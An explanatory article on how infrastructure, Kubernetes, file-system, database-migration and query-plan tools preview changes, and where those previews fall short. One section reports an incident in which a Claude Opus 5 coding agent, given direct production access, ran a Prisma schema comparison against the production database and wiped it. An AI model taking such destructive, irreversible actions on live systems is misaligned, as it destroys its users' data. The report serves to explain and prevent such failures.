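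The preview would then show the approver one new account, but the update would create an account and a grant. A saved update plan prevents this by allowing only the operations it contains, so Pulumi stops with an error when the program tries to create the grant. However, Pulumi checks each operation as it reaches it rather than checking the whole plan first. By the time it stops, it has already created Ana's account, and the change is left half finished. Pulumi describes the format of these plans as experimental.

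According to Pulumi, developers mostly run into the problem when they need one resource for every item in a list. A list of unknown length is harder to preview than an unknown ID, because the tool can't determine how many objects to show. Pulumi advises splitting the program in two, so that the first part has already run and produced the values by the time the second part reads them. The approver gets two complete previews, but has to approve the first change before seeing the second.

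### The route between two states

A desired-state preview compares the current state with the desired one, so it can omit what happens between them. When a change requires replacing a resource, Pulumi's preview shows a single step unless the user asks for the details. Pulumi's *Deployment Steps* describes this "replace" step as a logical marker, with separate steps doing the creation and deletion. If the resource is a server, users may notice nothing when Pulumi creates the new one first, but when it deletes the old one first, they have no server until the new one is ready.

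Terraform's `-/+` symbol shows that the old server will be destroyed before its replacement is created, but not how long the gap will last. The order can also affect cleanup. According to HashiCorp's documentation, if the user tells Terraform to create the replacement first, cleanup commands attached to the old server won't run.

An engineer who reads the script "stop the server, change its size, start the server" can see the outage that the t2.large plan didn't show. But the engineer has to work out the final state, which gets harder as the script gets longer.

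Many scripts are short or predictable enough to preview exactly. Marquette's file deletion is an imperative action, and its preview is exact as long as the folder doesn't change. The same is true of many scripts that copy files or set fixed values, because none of their steps depends on the result of an earlier one. Many of the rest can be previewed by running them on a copy of the system.

The preview of Ana's script fails because the accounts system hasn't assigned her ID yet, and no analysis of the script could supply the number. This problem is separate from the general limits on analyzing programs. Following Alan Turing's work of 1936, computer scientists know that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether it will eventually stop, and similar results cover most other questions about what programs do. OpenTofu's remark that provisioners can in principle take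 any action sounds like an appeal to these results. But they only rule out a method that works for every program, and approvers usually want to know about one script run once on one system. Ana's script, for example, has three lines and obviously stops.

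## Rehearsing a change without saving it

Some changes are easier to carry out than to predict. A tool can preview such a change by running it without saving the result, as Kubernetes does in its dry run, or by running it on a copy of the files and reporting what happened. Both methods use largely the same code as the real change, so the previews can include effects that nobody thought to predict.

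### From the request to the returned object

Kubernetes stores a description, called an *object*, of everything it runs. A *Deployment*, for example, specifies how many copies of an application to run and which *container image* (a package of the application and the files it needs) to use. To change an object, a user sends a request to a program called the API server. If the request includes the setting `dryRun=All`, the server handles it roughly as follows:

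1. It checks that the user has permission to make the change.
2. If the request contains only part of an object, it merges that part with the existing object. It also gives empty fields their default values.
3. It passes the object to the admission controllers that may alter it.
4. It validates the result, checking for example that number fields contain numbers.
5. It passes the object to the admission controllers that can only accept or reject it.
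6. It returns the finished object to the user without storing it.

Kubernetes applies the same permission rules to dry runs and real requests, so anyone who previews a change must have the right to make it. A company can't use these rules alone to let a person or program preview changes but not apply them.

Kubernetes also has a client-side dry run, in which the command-line program kubectl prints the object it would send without contacting the server. It misses everything in the list above. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* gives the example of names for custom types of object, which only the server validates.

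The two versions were easy to confuse because, for some time, plain `--dry-run` meant the client-side one. The developers wrote in their Kubernetes design proposal that the option for the server-side version was "too hard to find", although it often did what people expected. They planned to require users to write `--dry-run=client` or `--dry-run=server`.

The returned object can be long, and most of it is usually unchanged, so `kubectl diff` compares it with the live object and prints only the differences. Because the comparison uses the server's response, it includes default values, changes by admission controllers and any reordering of lists during the merge. A script can also use the exit code, which according to Kubernetes' *kubectl diff* is 0 if there are no differences, 1 if there are some and higher if the comparison failed.

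The server handles each object separately, so a dry run can fail when one new object depends on another. Suppose a file creates a *namespace*, which is a named area for a team's objects, and a Deployment inside it. In a dry run the server never stores the namespace, so it should reject the Deployment because its namespace doesn't exist. Ana's script failed the same way when the dry run skipped creating her account.

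### Checks that change something themselves

Companies can add their own admission controllers as *webhooks*, which are separate services that the API server calls while handling a request. A webhook might add a security setting to every application or reject images from unknown publishers. It might also change another system, such as the company's billing system, and the API server can't prevent or undo that change.

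Some built-in controllers have side effects too. The quota controller, for instance, subtracts each request from a team's remaining quota. Without special handling, a team could use up its quota by previewing the same change repeatedly. The Kubernetes developers adapted the built-in controllers, but they couldn't rewrite every company's webhooks.

Kubernetes requires each admission webhook to declare whether it has side effects. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two acceptable declarations. `None` means the webhook never has side effects. `NoneOnDryRun` means it may have side effects but suppresses them when the server marks a request as a dry run. If a dry-run request would go to a webhook without either declaration, the server doesn't call the webhook and the dry run fails.

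The refusal is inconvenient, since one old webhook can block the preview of every change it applies to. But skipping the webhook, as Ansible's check mode does with unsupported modules, would be worse, because the preview would show an object that the webhook hadn't checked or altered.

The server relies on the declaration and cannot verify what a separate service does. According to the field's description in Materialize's *mutating webhook.rs*, older webhooks could declare `Some` or `Unknown`, but the current version accepts only the two safe values. Authors who haven't thought about dry runs must still pick one, and if they choose wrongly, previews cause real changes.

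A webhook can also make the preview differ from the result. By default, the server waits ten seconds for the webhook to respond. If it doesn't, the server either rejects the request or continues without it, depending on a setting. If the server continues, a slow webhook could time out during the dry run but respond in time to alter the real request.

### Values left blank

The 2018 design treated the values that the server generates as follows:

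| Value | In a dry run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Blank | The real request would get a different random value |
| Randomly generated name | Blank | The real request would get a different random value |
| Version number of a new object | Blank | It tracks stored versions, and the server stores nothing |
| Version number of an existing object | Unchanged | The stored object stays the same |
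| Time of creation or deletion | Filled in | The developers saw fewer ways to misuse it |

The current Kubernetes documentation doesn't promise that a dry run will leave unpredictable fields blank, and it lists any field set by an admission controller as unreliable. That includes values that would presumably be the same in the real run, such as a label that a webhook always adds, as well as values that a webhook picks at random. The returned object doesn't show which kind a value is, so an approver who needs to rely on one has to find out how the webhook chooses it.

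### An image that doesn't exist

Suppose a Deployment runs three copies of the web server nginx, as in an example from the Kubernetes documentation. Its owner wants to update the image but mistypes the name. The typing error below comes from a training exercise by the cloud company Exoscale, and a shortened diff would look like this:

```
       containers:
       - name: nginx
-        image: nginx:1.14.2
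+        image: ngnix:1.26
```

The image name is valid text, so the dry run succeeds, and the diff is accurate. If the owner misses the swapped letters and applies the change, the server stores exactly the object it previewed.

The *controllers* act only after the change is saved. These are programs that compare the stored objects with what is running and try to make them match. The Deployment's controller starts a new copy of the application, but the machine chosen to run it can't download an image called "ngnix". In Exoscale's exercise, the single copy was still not running after about 80 minutes, and the system had logged the delayed download 351 times.

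Our owner is luckier because of how Kubernetes replaces old copies. Two settings limit how many copies may be missing and how many extra ones may run during an update. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* explains that percentages round down for missing copies and up for extra ones. With both limits at 25%, an update of three copies allows one extra copy and no missing ones. Kubernetes therefore starts one new copy, which never becomes ready, and leaves the three old ones running.

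A KodeKloud course shows the same fault with six copies. The update stops at "3 out of 6", and the old copies continue to serve visitors. That number fits the 25% limits, which would allow one missing copy and two extra, giving five old copies and three new ones. By default, Kubernetes marks the update as stalled after ten minutes without progress. The staged rollout limits the effect of a mistake that the dry run did not catch.

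The dry run wouldn't catch an image that downloads and then crashes either. Knative is a system that runs web services on Kubernetes, and its documentation page *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains that a dry run doesn't contact external systems to look up the image or check that the service is ready. A company could catch the typing error by adding a webhook that looks up every image name, but it would have to start the application to find the crash.

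Dry runs of deletions have a similar gap. Kubernetes can mark an object for deletion and then wait for other programs to clean up after it. A dry run doesn't store the mark, so the cleanup never begins and the preview can't show what the cleanup would remove.

### Running a command on a copy

A command that changes files can run in full without altering the originals if its changes go to a copy. Copying a whole disk would be slow, so tools often use *copy-on-write*. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), a paper on running AI agents, explains that the copies share each file until one of them first writes to it, and the system makes a separate version only then.

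The Linux command `try` uses this method to preview other commands. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, illustrate it with a script from a language model that had to clean up its own folder:

```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

The part in quotation marks should produce the folder's location. It does so by removing everything after the last slash in the name by which the user started the script. If the user types `sh delete.sh`, the name has no slash. The script then tries to enter a folder called "delete.sh", which is a file, and fails. The quoted part comes out empty, so the command becomes `rm -fr /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Few people would see this in the script, but it is obvious in the preview:

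```
$ try sh delete.sh
/home (deleted)
/etc (deleted)
...
Apply these changes? [y/i/N]
```

`try` gives the script a combined view of two layers. The lower layer is the real disk, which the script can read but not change, and the upper layer starts empty. When the script writes to a file, the new version goes into the upper layer. When it deletes a file, the system puts a marker there that hides the real one. At the end, the upper layer contains all the file changes, and `try` lists them.

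If the user agrees, `try` moves the new files into place and deletes those marked for deletion. It doesn't run the script again, so the user gets exactly the files they previewed. Someone who discards the changes and then runs the script normally may get a different result, because the second run could download a newer package or find different files.

In 25 test cases, Lamprou and colleagues found that the files after a commit were identical to those after a normal run. They also compared `try` with the built-in dry runs of five commands. Three gave the same report as `try`, and `rename` differed only in wording, since `try` listed each renamed file as one deletion and one creation. The fifth, rsync, left some effects out of its log file during a dry run, and `try` reported them. The built-in dry runs did well in this small comparison and were faster, averaging 0.03 seconds against 0.26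 for `try`. But a built-in dry run follows a separate path through the program, so the program's author has to keep the two paths consistent.

`try` can also run one command on top of another's uncommitted changes. In Sumegi's makefile, the `logs` directory would then exist in the upper layer when the next command needed it.

Copies can now be made quickly enough to use one for every step an AI agent takes. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which creating a copy took less than 350 microseconds. An agent can try several fixes in separate copies and commit only the one that passes the tests. In the file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), only the user, not the agent, can commit or discard changes.

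Reviewing the changes still takes effort. Some commands change so many files that Lamprou and colleagues offer an add-on that uses a language model to summarize the list. The user then approves the changes based on a summary that may omit an important one. Users can also commit only some of the changes, but this can fail if, for example, they accept a new file and reject the folder it belongs in.

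### What a copy cannot reproduce

The copy covers only files. Other effects either happen for real during the rehearsal or don't happen at all:

| What the command does | During the rehearsal | If the user commits |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a file | The change goes to the upper layer | The change takes effect |
| Sends an email | The email goes out | The email has already gone |
| Signals a running program to reload its settings | The signal doesn't arrive | The program keeps its old settings |
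| Works on another user's files | The command may fail | Those changes are missing |

If the accounts system is an outside service, the first line of Ana's script creates her account for real, while `try` lists no changed files. `try` has an option to block the network, but then the script fails at its first line. Several students of the paper's authors ran AI agents inside `try`, some with access to email and messaging services. The authors note that the agents often used the network only to read. But if an agent sends a message, discarding the file changes doesn't recall it, and holding messages back for approval takes a different mechanism.

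The authors designed `try` to guard against accidents. They don't claim that it can contain a malicious program written specifically to escape it.

Other programs on the machine still see the old files until the commit, so a rehearsal can't show how they would react to the new ones. For example, a web server might stop working when its settings file changes. A rehearsal may also miss faults that appear only partway through a normal run, because a normal run changes files one by one over several minutes, while a commit may change them all within seconds.

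A rehearsal also lacks production load. A new version of an application may start normally in a rehearsal, then run out of memory when thousands of customers arrive. Testing a database migration on a copied database has the same limitation, because nobody else is using the copy.

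## Previewing database schema migrations

A database's *schema* describes its tables, including their names, their columns, the type of data in each column and the rules every row must satisfy. A *schema migration* is a change to the schema, such as adding a column for customers' phone numbers. Developers usually write it as a short file of commands in SQL, the language of relational databases. The team reviews the file with the rest of its code, and a tool later runs it on the live database. A single command can stop a website because other programs are reading and writing the same table while it runs.

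### Three ways to preview a migration

The simplest preview of a migration is the SQL it would run. The widely used migration tools Flyway, Liquibase and Alembic can print this SQL without running it, as can the Python web framework Django. The printed SQL is normally exact, but some migrations include steps in another language. If a Django migration fills a new column by running Python code, the output for that step is only a comment that the operation cannot be written as SQL.

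Atlas and Prisma can write the SQL for the developer. The developer edits a description of the desired schema, and the tool compares it with the current one and generates the commands that lead from one to the other, much as Terraform does for servers. To find the current schema, Prisma uses a *shadow database*, a disposable second database. Prisma's *About the shadow database*, written for version 6, describes the process roughly as follows:

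1. Prisma empties the shadow database and runs all of the project's earlier migrations in it.
2. It compares the result with the developer's own database and reports any difference as drift.
3. It compares the result with the desired schema and generates the SQL for the new migration.
4. It saves the SQL in a file and warns the developer if the commands would delete data.

A team can also run the migration on a recent copy of the production database, which shows whether the commands succeed on the real rows and roughly how long they take. Some hosting companies offer copy-on-write copies, called *branches*, that take little time and storage to create. On an idle copy, though, the migration never has to wait for another program, and waiting causes some of the worst failures. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, therefore claims too much in saying that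 a planned Prisma service, which will run this test before a deployment, will let customers "know with certainty" whether a migration is safe.

### What the SQL leaves out

PostgreSQL protects a table during a change with a *lock*, which makes conflicting commands wait. It has eight levels of table lock, and the SQL text doesn't show which one a command will take. The reader has to look it up in two pages of the manual, PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* and PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*:

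| Change | Lock | Do ordinary reads wait? | Do writes wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a column | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE | Yes | Yes |
| Forbid empty values in a column | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE | Yes | Yes |
| Add a foreign key (a required match in another table) | SHARE ROW EXCLUSIVE, on both tables | No | Yes |
| Build an index | SHARE | No | Yes |
| Build an index with the CONCURRENTLY option | SHARE UPDATE EXCLUSIVE | No | No |

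The duration of the lock matters as much as its level, and two similar lines can differ enormously:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN status text DEFAULT 'new';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN token uuid DEFAULT gen_random_uuid();
```

The first command is almost instant at any table size because PostgreSQL can record the word "new" once for all existing rows. The second needs a different random value in each row, so PostgreSQL rewrites the whole table and blocks every reader until it finishes. Paquier, in *Doc*, a correction to PostgreSQL's manual, states that a constant default avoids the rewrite but a *volatile* one, which can differ from row to row, does not. Ikeda (2025), in *Doc*, later told the developers that the manual still didn't mention that automatically numbered columns and columns whose custom type has its own rules also cause rewrites. A reviewer can't reasonably be expected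 to spot these cases from one line of SQL when the manual's own editors had missed them.

A migration may also add a rule that existing rows break. If a developer forbids empty email addresses, PostgreSQL scans the whole table under the lock and stops with an error if it finds a customer without one. The SQL is valid either way, and a test on an empty database will pass. A longer migration avoids the long lock:

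```
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD CONSTRAINT has_email CHECK (email IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;
ALTER TABLE customers VALIDATE CONSTRAINT has_email;
ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN email SET NOT NULL;
```

The first command applies the rule to new rows only, so it needs no scan. The second checks the old rows under a lock that lets other programs read and write. The third would normally scan the table again, but PostgreSQL skips the scan because the validated rule already proves that no email is empty. A reviewer who doesn't know these details would probably think the three commands are riskier than the single one they replace.

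Renaming a column causes a different problem. Suppose a developer changes `nickname` to `handle` in the desired schema. The tool has one description with `nickname` and another with `handle`, and either of these migrations would lead from the first to the second:

```
ALTER TABLE users RENAME COLUMN nickname TO handle;
```

```
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN nickname;
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN handle text;
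```

A migration that changes the name of a column holding users' nicknames can either rename the column or drop it and add a new one, which deletes everyone's nickname. Prisma and Alembic generate the second version by default, while Django asks the developer whether they renamed the column. The deletion is visible in the SQL, so a reviewer who knows what the developer intended can catch it. Checking the resulting schema won't reveal the deletion, because both versions produce the same columns.

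A genuine rename is also risky. It is instant, but it breaks every program still using the old name, according to a guide from the software vendor DB Pro. The guide recommends adding the new column, writing to both, copying the old values across, switching the programs over and then dropping the old column. That last step is the same `DROP COLUMN` command that a misread rename produces, and it is safe only because the earlier steps have copied the data and switched the programs over.

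### One slow report and 120,000 queries

Suppose an analyst starts a report that reads the `orders` table for ten minutes. A moment later, a migration adds a column to that table, which should take a few milliseconds. The website sends the table 200 queries a second.

The report holds an ACCESS SHARE lock, the weakest level, which conflicts only with ACCESS EXCLUSIVE. The migration needs ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, so it waits. The website's reads then wait too, even though they need only ACCESS SHARE, which is compatible with the report's lock. Someone who checks only the manual's table of conflicts could miss this. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a blog series on PostgreSQL's settings, explains that PostgreSQL compares each new request with the locks that other programs are waiting for, as well as with those they hold. Without that rule, a steady stream of readers could keep a writer waiting forever.

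Every later query on the table therefore queues behind the migration, and after ten minutes the queue would be:

200 queries per second × 600 seconds = 120,000 queries

A real server would run out of connections long before that. PostgreSQL accepts 100 by default, and each waiting query occupies one, so it would reach that limit in about half a second. Further queries, including those on other tables, would then fail or wait inside the application.

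The remedy is a limit on how long the migration may wait:

```
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN note text;
```

PostgreSQL lets a command wait indefinitely for a lock unless a limit is set. With a two-second limit, a command that can't get the lock in time fails, the queue clears, and the migration tool tries again later. Each failed attempt delays about 400 queries by at most two seconds. If the tool pauses for 30 seconds between attempts, it would fail 19 times during the report, delaying about 7,600 queries in total, and succeed on the twentieth attempt, about eight seconds after the report ends.

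*All Your GUCs in a Row* describes two gaps in the limit. The limit restricts how long a command waits for a lock but not how long it then holds the lock, so a command that rewrites the table can get its lock at once and block everyone for an hour. It also applies to each lock separately, so a migration with five commands could wait nearly ten seconds in total before it fails.

The limit can even cause damage when a migration builds an index with the CONCURRENTLY option. Such a build spends much of its time waiting for older transactions to finish, and PostgreSQL counts those waits toward the limit. On a busy table, a two-second limit would probably cancel the build and leave behind an invalid index that someone has to find and delete. Migration tools should lift the limit for these builds, but the printed SQL may not show whether they do, because many tools set it outside the migration file.

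### Trying a change and rolling it back

PostgreSQL allows most schema changes inside a *transaction*, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. A developer can therefore carry out a migration for real, inspect the result and cancel it:

```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN email SET NOT NULL;
ROLLBACK;
```

If any customer has no email address, the third line fails. If it succeeds, the last line undoes the change. A few commands, including concurrent index builds, can't run this way. Running a migration this way is an excellent rehearsal on a copy of the database. On the live database, though, PostgreSQL takes the real lock and normally holds it until the transaction ends, so other programs can't even read the customers table while PostgreSQL scans it for missing addresses.

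In principle, a tool could make the change in a transaction on the live database, show the approver the actual result, and commit it only after approval. The preview would be close to perfect, but the table would be unavailable while the approver read it. This makes it especially important to follow the PostgreSQL manual's advice that applications not hold transactions open while waiting for user input.

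The three-step email migration also loses its advantage if a tool wraps the whole file in one transaction. The ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock from the first command then lasts through the scan in the second, so the migration blocks readers for about as long as the simple version does. The commands have to run in separate transactions, so if the second fails, the first stays in place. The reviewer needs to know how the tool groups the commands as well as what they are.

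In MySQL, each schema change commits immediately, along with any unfinished work before it in the same transaction. The rehearsal above, run in MySQL, would make the change permanent, and the rollback would do nothing. If the fifth command of a MySQL migration fails, the first four remain in effect, whereas PostgreSQL can undo all of them. A MySQL team that wants to rehearse a migration therefore needs a copy of the table.

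### Copying the table first

gh-ost, a tool that GitHub's engineers wrote for MySQL, makes such a copy part of the migration itself. It works in three stages:

1. **Copy.** gh-ost creates an empty *ghost table* with the same structure as the original, makes the schema change there, and copies the existing rows across in small batches.
2. **Catch up.** Meanwhile, it reads MySQL's log of changes and repeats every new change to the original table in the ghost table.
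3. **Swap.** When the two match, it briefly blocks writes and renames both tables, so that the ghost table takes the original's name.

The slow work happens on a table that no other program uses, and the team can stop it at any time before the swap. Migrations take longer this way, and GitHub's often take weeks.

By default, gh-ost only previews the migration. In this no-op mode it checks its permissions, creates the ghost table, applies the schema change to it and prints the new table's definition. It doesn't copy any rows or swap the tables, so it can catch an invalid schema change but not a problem with the data. The user has to add the `--execute` option to migrate the real table.

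A second mode also tests the data. Large MySQL systems have *replicas*, servers that continuously repeat the main server's changes. With the `--test-on-replica` option, gh-ost copies the whole table on a replica. It then stops that replica's updates, swaps the tables, swaps them back, and leaves both in place so the team can compare their contents.

The swap can still go wrong in production. GitHub (2021) reported an outage that began at 20:40 UTC on 27 November 2021 and lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. A migration of a large MySQL table had reached its final rename when many of the replicas serving production reads locked up and crashed. The remaining replicas had to take on their load, and soon too few were working to handle the site's requests. The outage affected code hosting, the API, automated builds and other core services.

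GitHub's engineers moved replicas from internal work into production, but that wasn't enough. Replicas that had recovered crashed again under the load. The engineers finally stopped sending production traffic to the broken replicas until they had processed the rename, accepting a longer outage to protect the data. Writes kept working throughout, and GitHub found no corrupted data.

GitHub's account doesn't name the migration tool, although the final rename matches how gh-ost works. *ALTER TABLE took down GitHub!*, an explainer by the engineer Bhayani, also describes a ghost table. Neither of gh-ost's previews would likely catch this failure. No-op mode never swaps the tables, and the replica test swaps them only after stopping the replica's updates, but GitHub's replicas failed while processing a rename under production load. GitHub paused its schema migrations while it investigated. It also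 planned to keep splitting its databases into parts so that it could roll out migrations in stages, starting with one part.

### A comparison that erased the database

The shadow database can put production data at risk, as Prisma's documentation warns. Some hosting companies don't let a program create and delete databases, so the developer has to create the shadow database and give Prisma its address. Prisma empties whatever database is at that address, so if the developer enters the production address by mistake, the preview deletes the production data.

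In late July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made this mistake while working as an agent in the company's Claude Code program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) excerpts a Reddit post in which the developer complains that the agent wiped the database within ten minutes and that older models had never done so on the same project. The fullest description is in a Russian news report, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). Its title, which translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame", is the agent's message to the developer.

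According to Antipov, the developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix schema problems without asking. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations.

The reset affected all 22 tables, whose data included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations had never contained them. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

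The agent ran a command to show the difference between two schemas, though some reports call this a migration. Antipov recommends doing a dry run and reviewing the changes before any dangerous command. That is sensible in general, but it wouldn't have helped here because the preview was itself the dangerous command. The word "diff" would suggest to someone asked to approve it that the command only reads data. To see the danger, they would have had to know that one of its options names a database to erase, and to recognise the address as production.

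People make the same mistake. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, a post on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, yousefnijim (2026) described running the same command against a production database on 17 July. All 37 tables still existed afterwards and all 44 migrations showed as applied, but every table was empty, so comparing schemas would have found nothing wrong. Another customer, azarapersi, lost every table of a live business's database and had no backups (*Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*). Neither post mentions an AI agent, and Railway told both customers that it couldn't recover the data.

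By July 2021, Prisma's developers knew that its migration commands could surprise people. Lightrun's *npx prisma migrate dev create only actually resets database* reproduces a bug report about an option that should only write a migration file, but Prisma asked for permission to erase the database. In a reply that month, the user tomhoule classed this as working as intended "but counter-intuitive".

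Madden, writing on Prisma's blog two days after the July 2026 case, blames the tools more than the agents. Prisma 8 compares two recorded versions of the schema instead of using a shadow database. The comparison doesn't connect to any database, so it can't run against the wrong one. Prisma 8 also labels each migration step by type, such as "destructive" for steps that delete data, and a policy gate can check the label.

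But an offline comparison can't detect drift. Prisma 8 instead stores a marker in each database recording its schema version, and it won't run a migration that starts from a different version. The developer learns of a mismatch only when Prisma connects to the real database, by which time the team may already have approved the SQL.

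## Query execution plans: estimates compared with what happens

A *query execution plan* describes how a database will carry out one command, most often a search. An SQL query specifies which rows the user wants but not how to find them, and there may be thousands of ways. The database's *query optimizer* picks one, and the user can ask to see it before running the query, along with an estimate of the work involved. Every valid plan gives the same answer, so a bad estimate can make a query slow or make it use more resources than it needs, but it can't make the answer wrong.

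A plan doesn't show which data a command will change. In PostgreSQL, the plan for a deletion looks roughly like this (the numbers are invented):

```
EXPLAIN DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01';

 Delete on customers
   ->  Seq Scan on customers  (cost=0.00..23334.00 rows=41200 width=6)
         Filter: (last_order < '2020-01-01'::date)
```

PostgreSQL estimates that it will read the whole table and delete about 41,200 customers, but the plan doesn't list them. If deleting a customer also deletes their orders, the plan omits those deletions, because PostgreSQL performs them in triggers, which a plain `EXPLAIN` doesn't show. To find out which customers the statement would delete, someone has to run a `SELECT` with the same condition.

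### From statistics to a plan

PostgreSQL's optimizer reaches its choice in four steps:

1. **Statistics.** A command called `ANALYZE` reads a random sample of each table. For each column, it records the most common values, the spread of the others and the number of distinct values.
2. **Row estimates.** From the statistics, the optimizer estimates what fraction of rows meets each condition, and multiplies the fraction by the size of the table.
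3. **Cost.** It adds up the disk pages it would read and the rows it would process, each with a weight.
4. **Choice.** It repeats this for many alternative plans and takes the cheapest.

The *EXPLAIN* page of the PostgreSQL manual gives an example in which the optimizer estimates a cost of 155.00 for reading a whole table of 10,000 rows. By default, each disk page adds 1 to the cost and each row adds 0.01, so the rows account for 100 and the pages for the other 55. When the query asks only for rows where an indexed column equals 4, the optimizer estimates one matching row and uses the index, at an estimated cost of 5.98.

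A *join* combines rows from two tables that match on some column. PostgreSQL estimates the size of a join as

rows = (rows in A × rows in B) / (the larger number of distinct values in the matching column)

When a query joins one million customers to 20 million orders on customer number, the planner estimates 20 million rows, one for each order. If a condition leaves only 100 customers, the estimate falls to 2,000 rows. An error in the estimated number of customers therefore causes a proportional error in the estimated number of orders.

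According to *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2015), these formulas assume that all values except the most common ones occur equally often. They also assume that when two columns are joined, every value in the column with fewer distinct values has a match in the other. Finally, they assume that conditions are independent, so knowing that one is true gives no information about whether another is.

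### Two conditions that always coincide

Suppose 1% of the million customers live in Northport and 1% have the postcode 4400. A query asks for customers who meet both conditions. Assuming independence, the optimizer expects

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100 rows

But 4400 is Northport's only postcode, so the same people meet both conditions and the query finds 10,000 rows. The usual measure of such an error is the *q-error*, the larger of estimate/actual and actual/estimate, which here is 10,000/100 = 100. A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. The measure ignores direction, so an estimate of one million rows would also score 100.

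The damage comes when the optimizer uses the estimate to choose a join method. Suppose the query also asks for these customers' orders. An *index nested-loop join* takes the customers one at a time and looks up each one's orders through an index. A *hash join* puts the customers into a lookup table in memory and then reads all 20 million orders once. If one lookup takes 10 milliseconds and reading all the orders takes 20 seconds, the choice looks like this:

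| Customers | Index nested-loop join | Hash join |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (estimated) | 1 second | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 (actual) | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |

The optimizer picks the first method, expecting the query to take one second, but it takes 100 seconds. The two methods take equally long at 2,000 customers. An estimate of 1,900 would have led to the same slow method and an estimate of 2,100 to the faster one, although their q-errors are nearly equal (5.3 and 4.8). If Northport had only 500 such customers, the estimate of 100 would still have led to the faster method. The q-error measures how far off an estimate is, but not how much it slows the query, which depends on the alternative methods.

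An administrator can have PostgreSQL collect extra statistics on how town and postcode depend on each other, which should fix this query. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the fix works only for columns in the same table. Leis and colleagues give a harder example, in which actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films. The actor's birthplace and the film's country are in different tables, and none of the systems they tested could detect the link.

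### EXPLAIN and EXPLAIN ANALYZE

`EXPLAIN` prints the plan and its estimates without running the command. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the command and prints the real figures next to the estimates. (It is separate from the `ANALYZE` command that collects statistics.) For the Northport query, the first part of the output might be:

```
 Seq Scan on customers  (cost=0.00..25834.00 rows=100 width=86)
                        (actual time=0.02..91.40 rows=10000 loops=1)
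   Filter: ((town = 'Northport') AND (postcode = '4400'))
   Rows Removed by Filter: 990000
```

The q-error of 100 is visible at once, but the actual figures are exact only because the database has run the statement. It discards the results of a search, but in the manual's words "other side effects of the statement will happen as usual". `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` therefore deletes the rows, and a rule that allows everything starting with `EXPLAIN` would allow it. As with the Prisma command that compared schemas and erased a database, the name suggests that the command only reports.

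For commands that change data, PostgreSQL recommends the same trick that works for schema changes, a transaction that ends in a rollback:

```
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01';
ROLLBACK;
```

The last line restores the customers. Until then, any other program that tries to update one of them has to wait. As with `try`, discarding the changes doesn't recall messages that a trigger has already sent to other systems.

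`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` is also a poor preview of a slow query. It takes at least as long as the query, and the extra measurements sometimes make it take significantly longer. A user who wants to know whether a report will run for four hours would have to wait that long to find out. The reported figures also leave out the time to send the results over the network. The command is more useful afterwards, for checking how accurate the estimates were.

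### The Join Order Benchmark

In 2015, Leis and colleagues made that check on a large scale. They used a May 2013 copy of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), with 21 tables of films, people and companies, rather than the artificial data found in most standard database tests. The programs that generate artificial data rely on the same assumptions as the optimizers, so the estimates look better than they would in real use. The group then wrote the 113 queries of the *Join Order Benchmark*, such as one for the ratings and release dates of all films by American companies. Each query has between 3 and 16 joins, with an average of 8.

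The group tested PostgreSQL, the research system HyPer and three unnamed commercial databases. A query with eight joins has many partial results, and an optimizer may need to estimate the size of any of them. For each partial result, the group recorded every system's estimate and counted the actual rows, which gave more than 100,000 estimates to check.

For conditions on a single table, the estimates were good. The median q-error was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all five systems, although PostgreSQL's worst was 207 and one commercial system's worst was 104,000. Joins were much harder. The table shows the share of estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more:

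| Joins | PostgreSQL | Best commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

The errors grow because each join starts from the estimate for the previous one. If each join adds a fourfold underestimate, the estimate after three joins is 64 times too low. All five systems tended to underestimate because rows that meet one condition are more likely to meet the others than they would be if the conditions were independent.

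PostgreSQL's estimates also changed with the order in which the user wrote the tables and conditions. For one query with two joins, it estimated 3, 9, 128 or 310 rows, when the true number was 2,600. When the group replaced PostgreSQL's rough counts of distinct values with exact ones, the underestimation got worse. The rough counts had been too low, which raised the row estimates and offset part of the underestimation.

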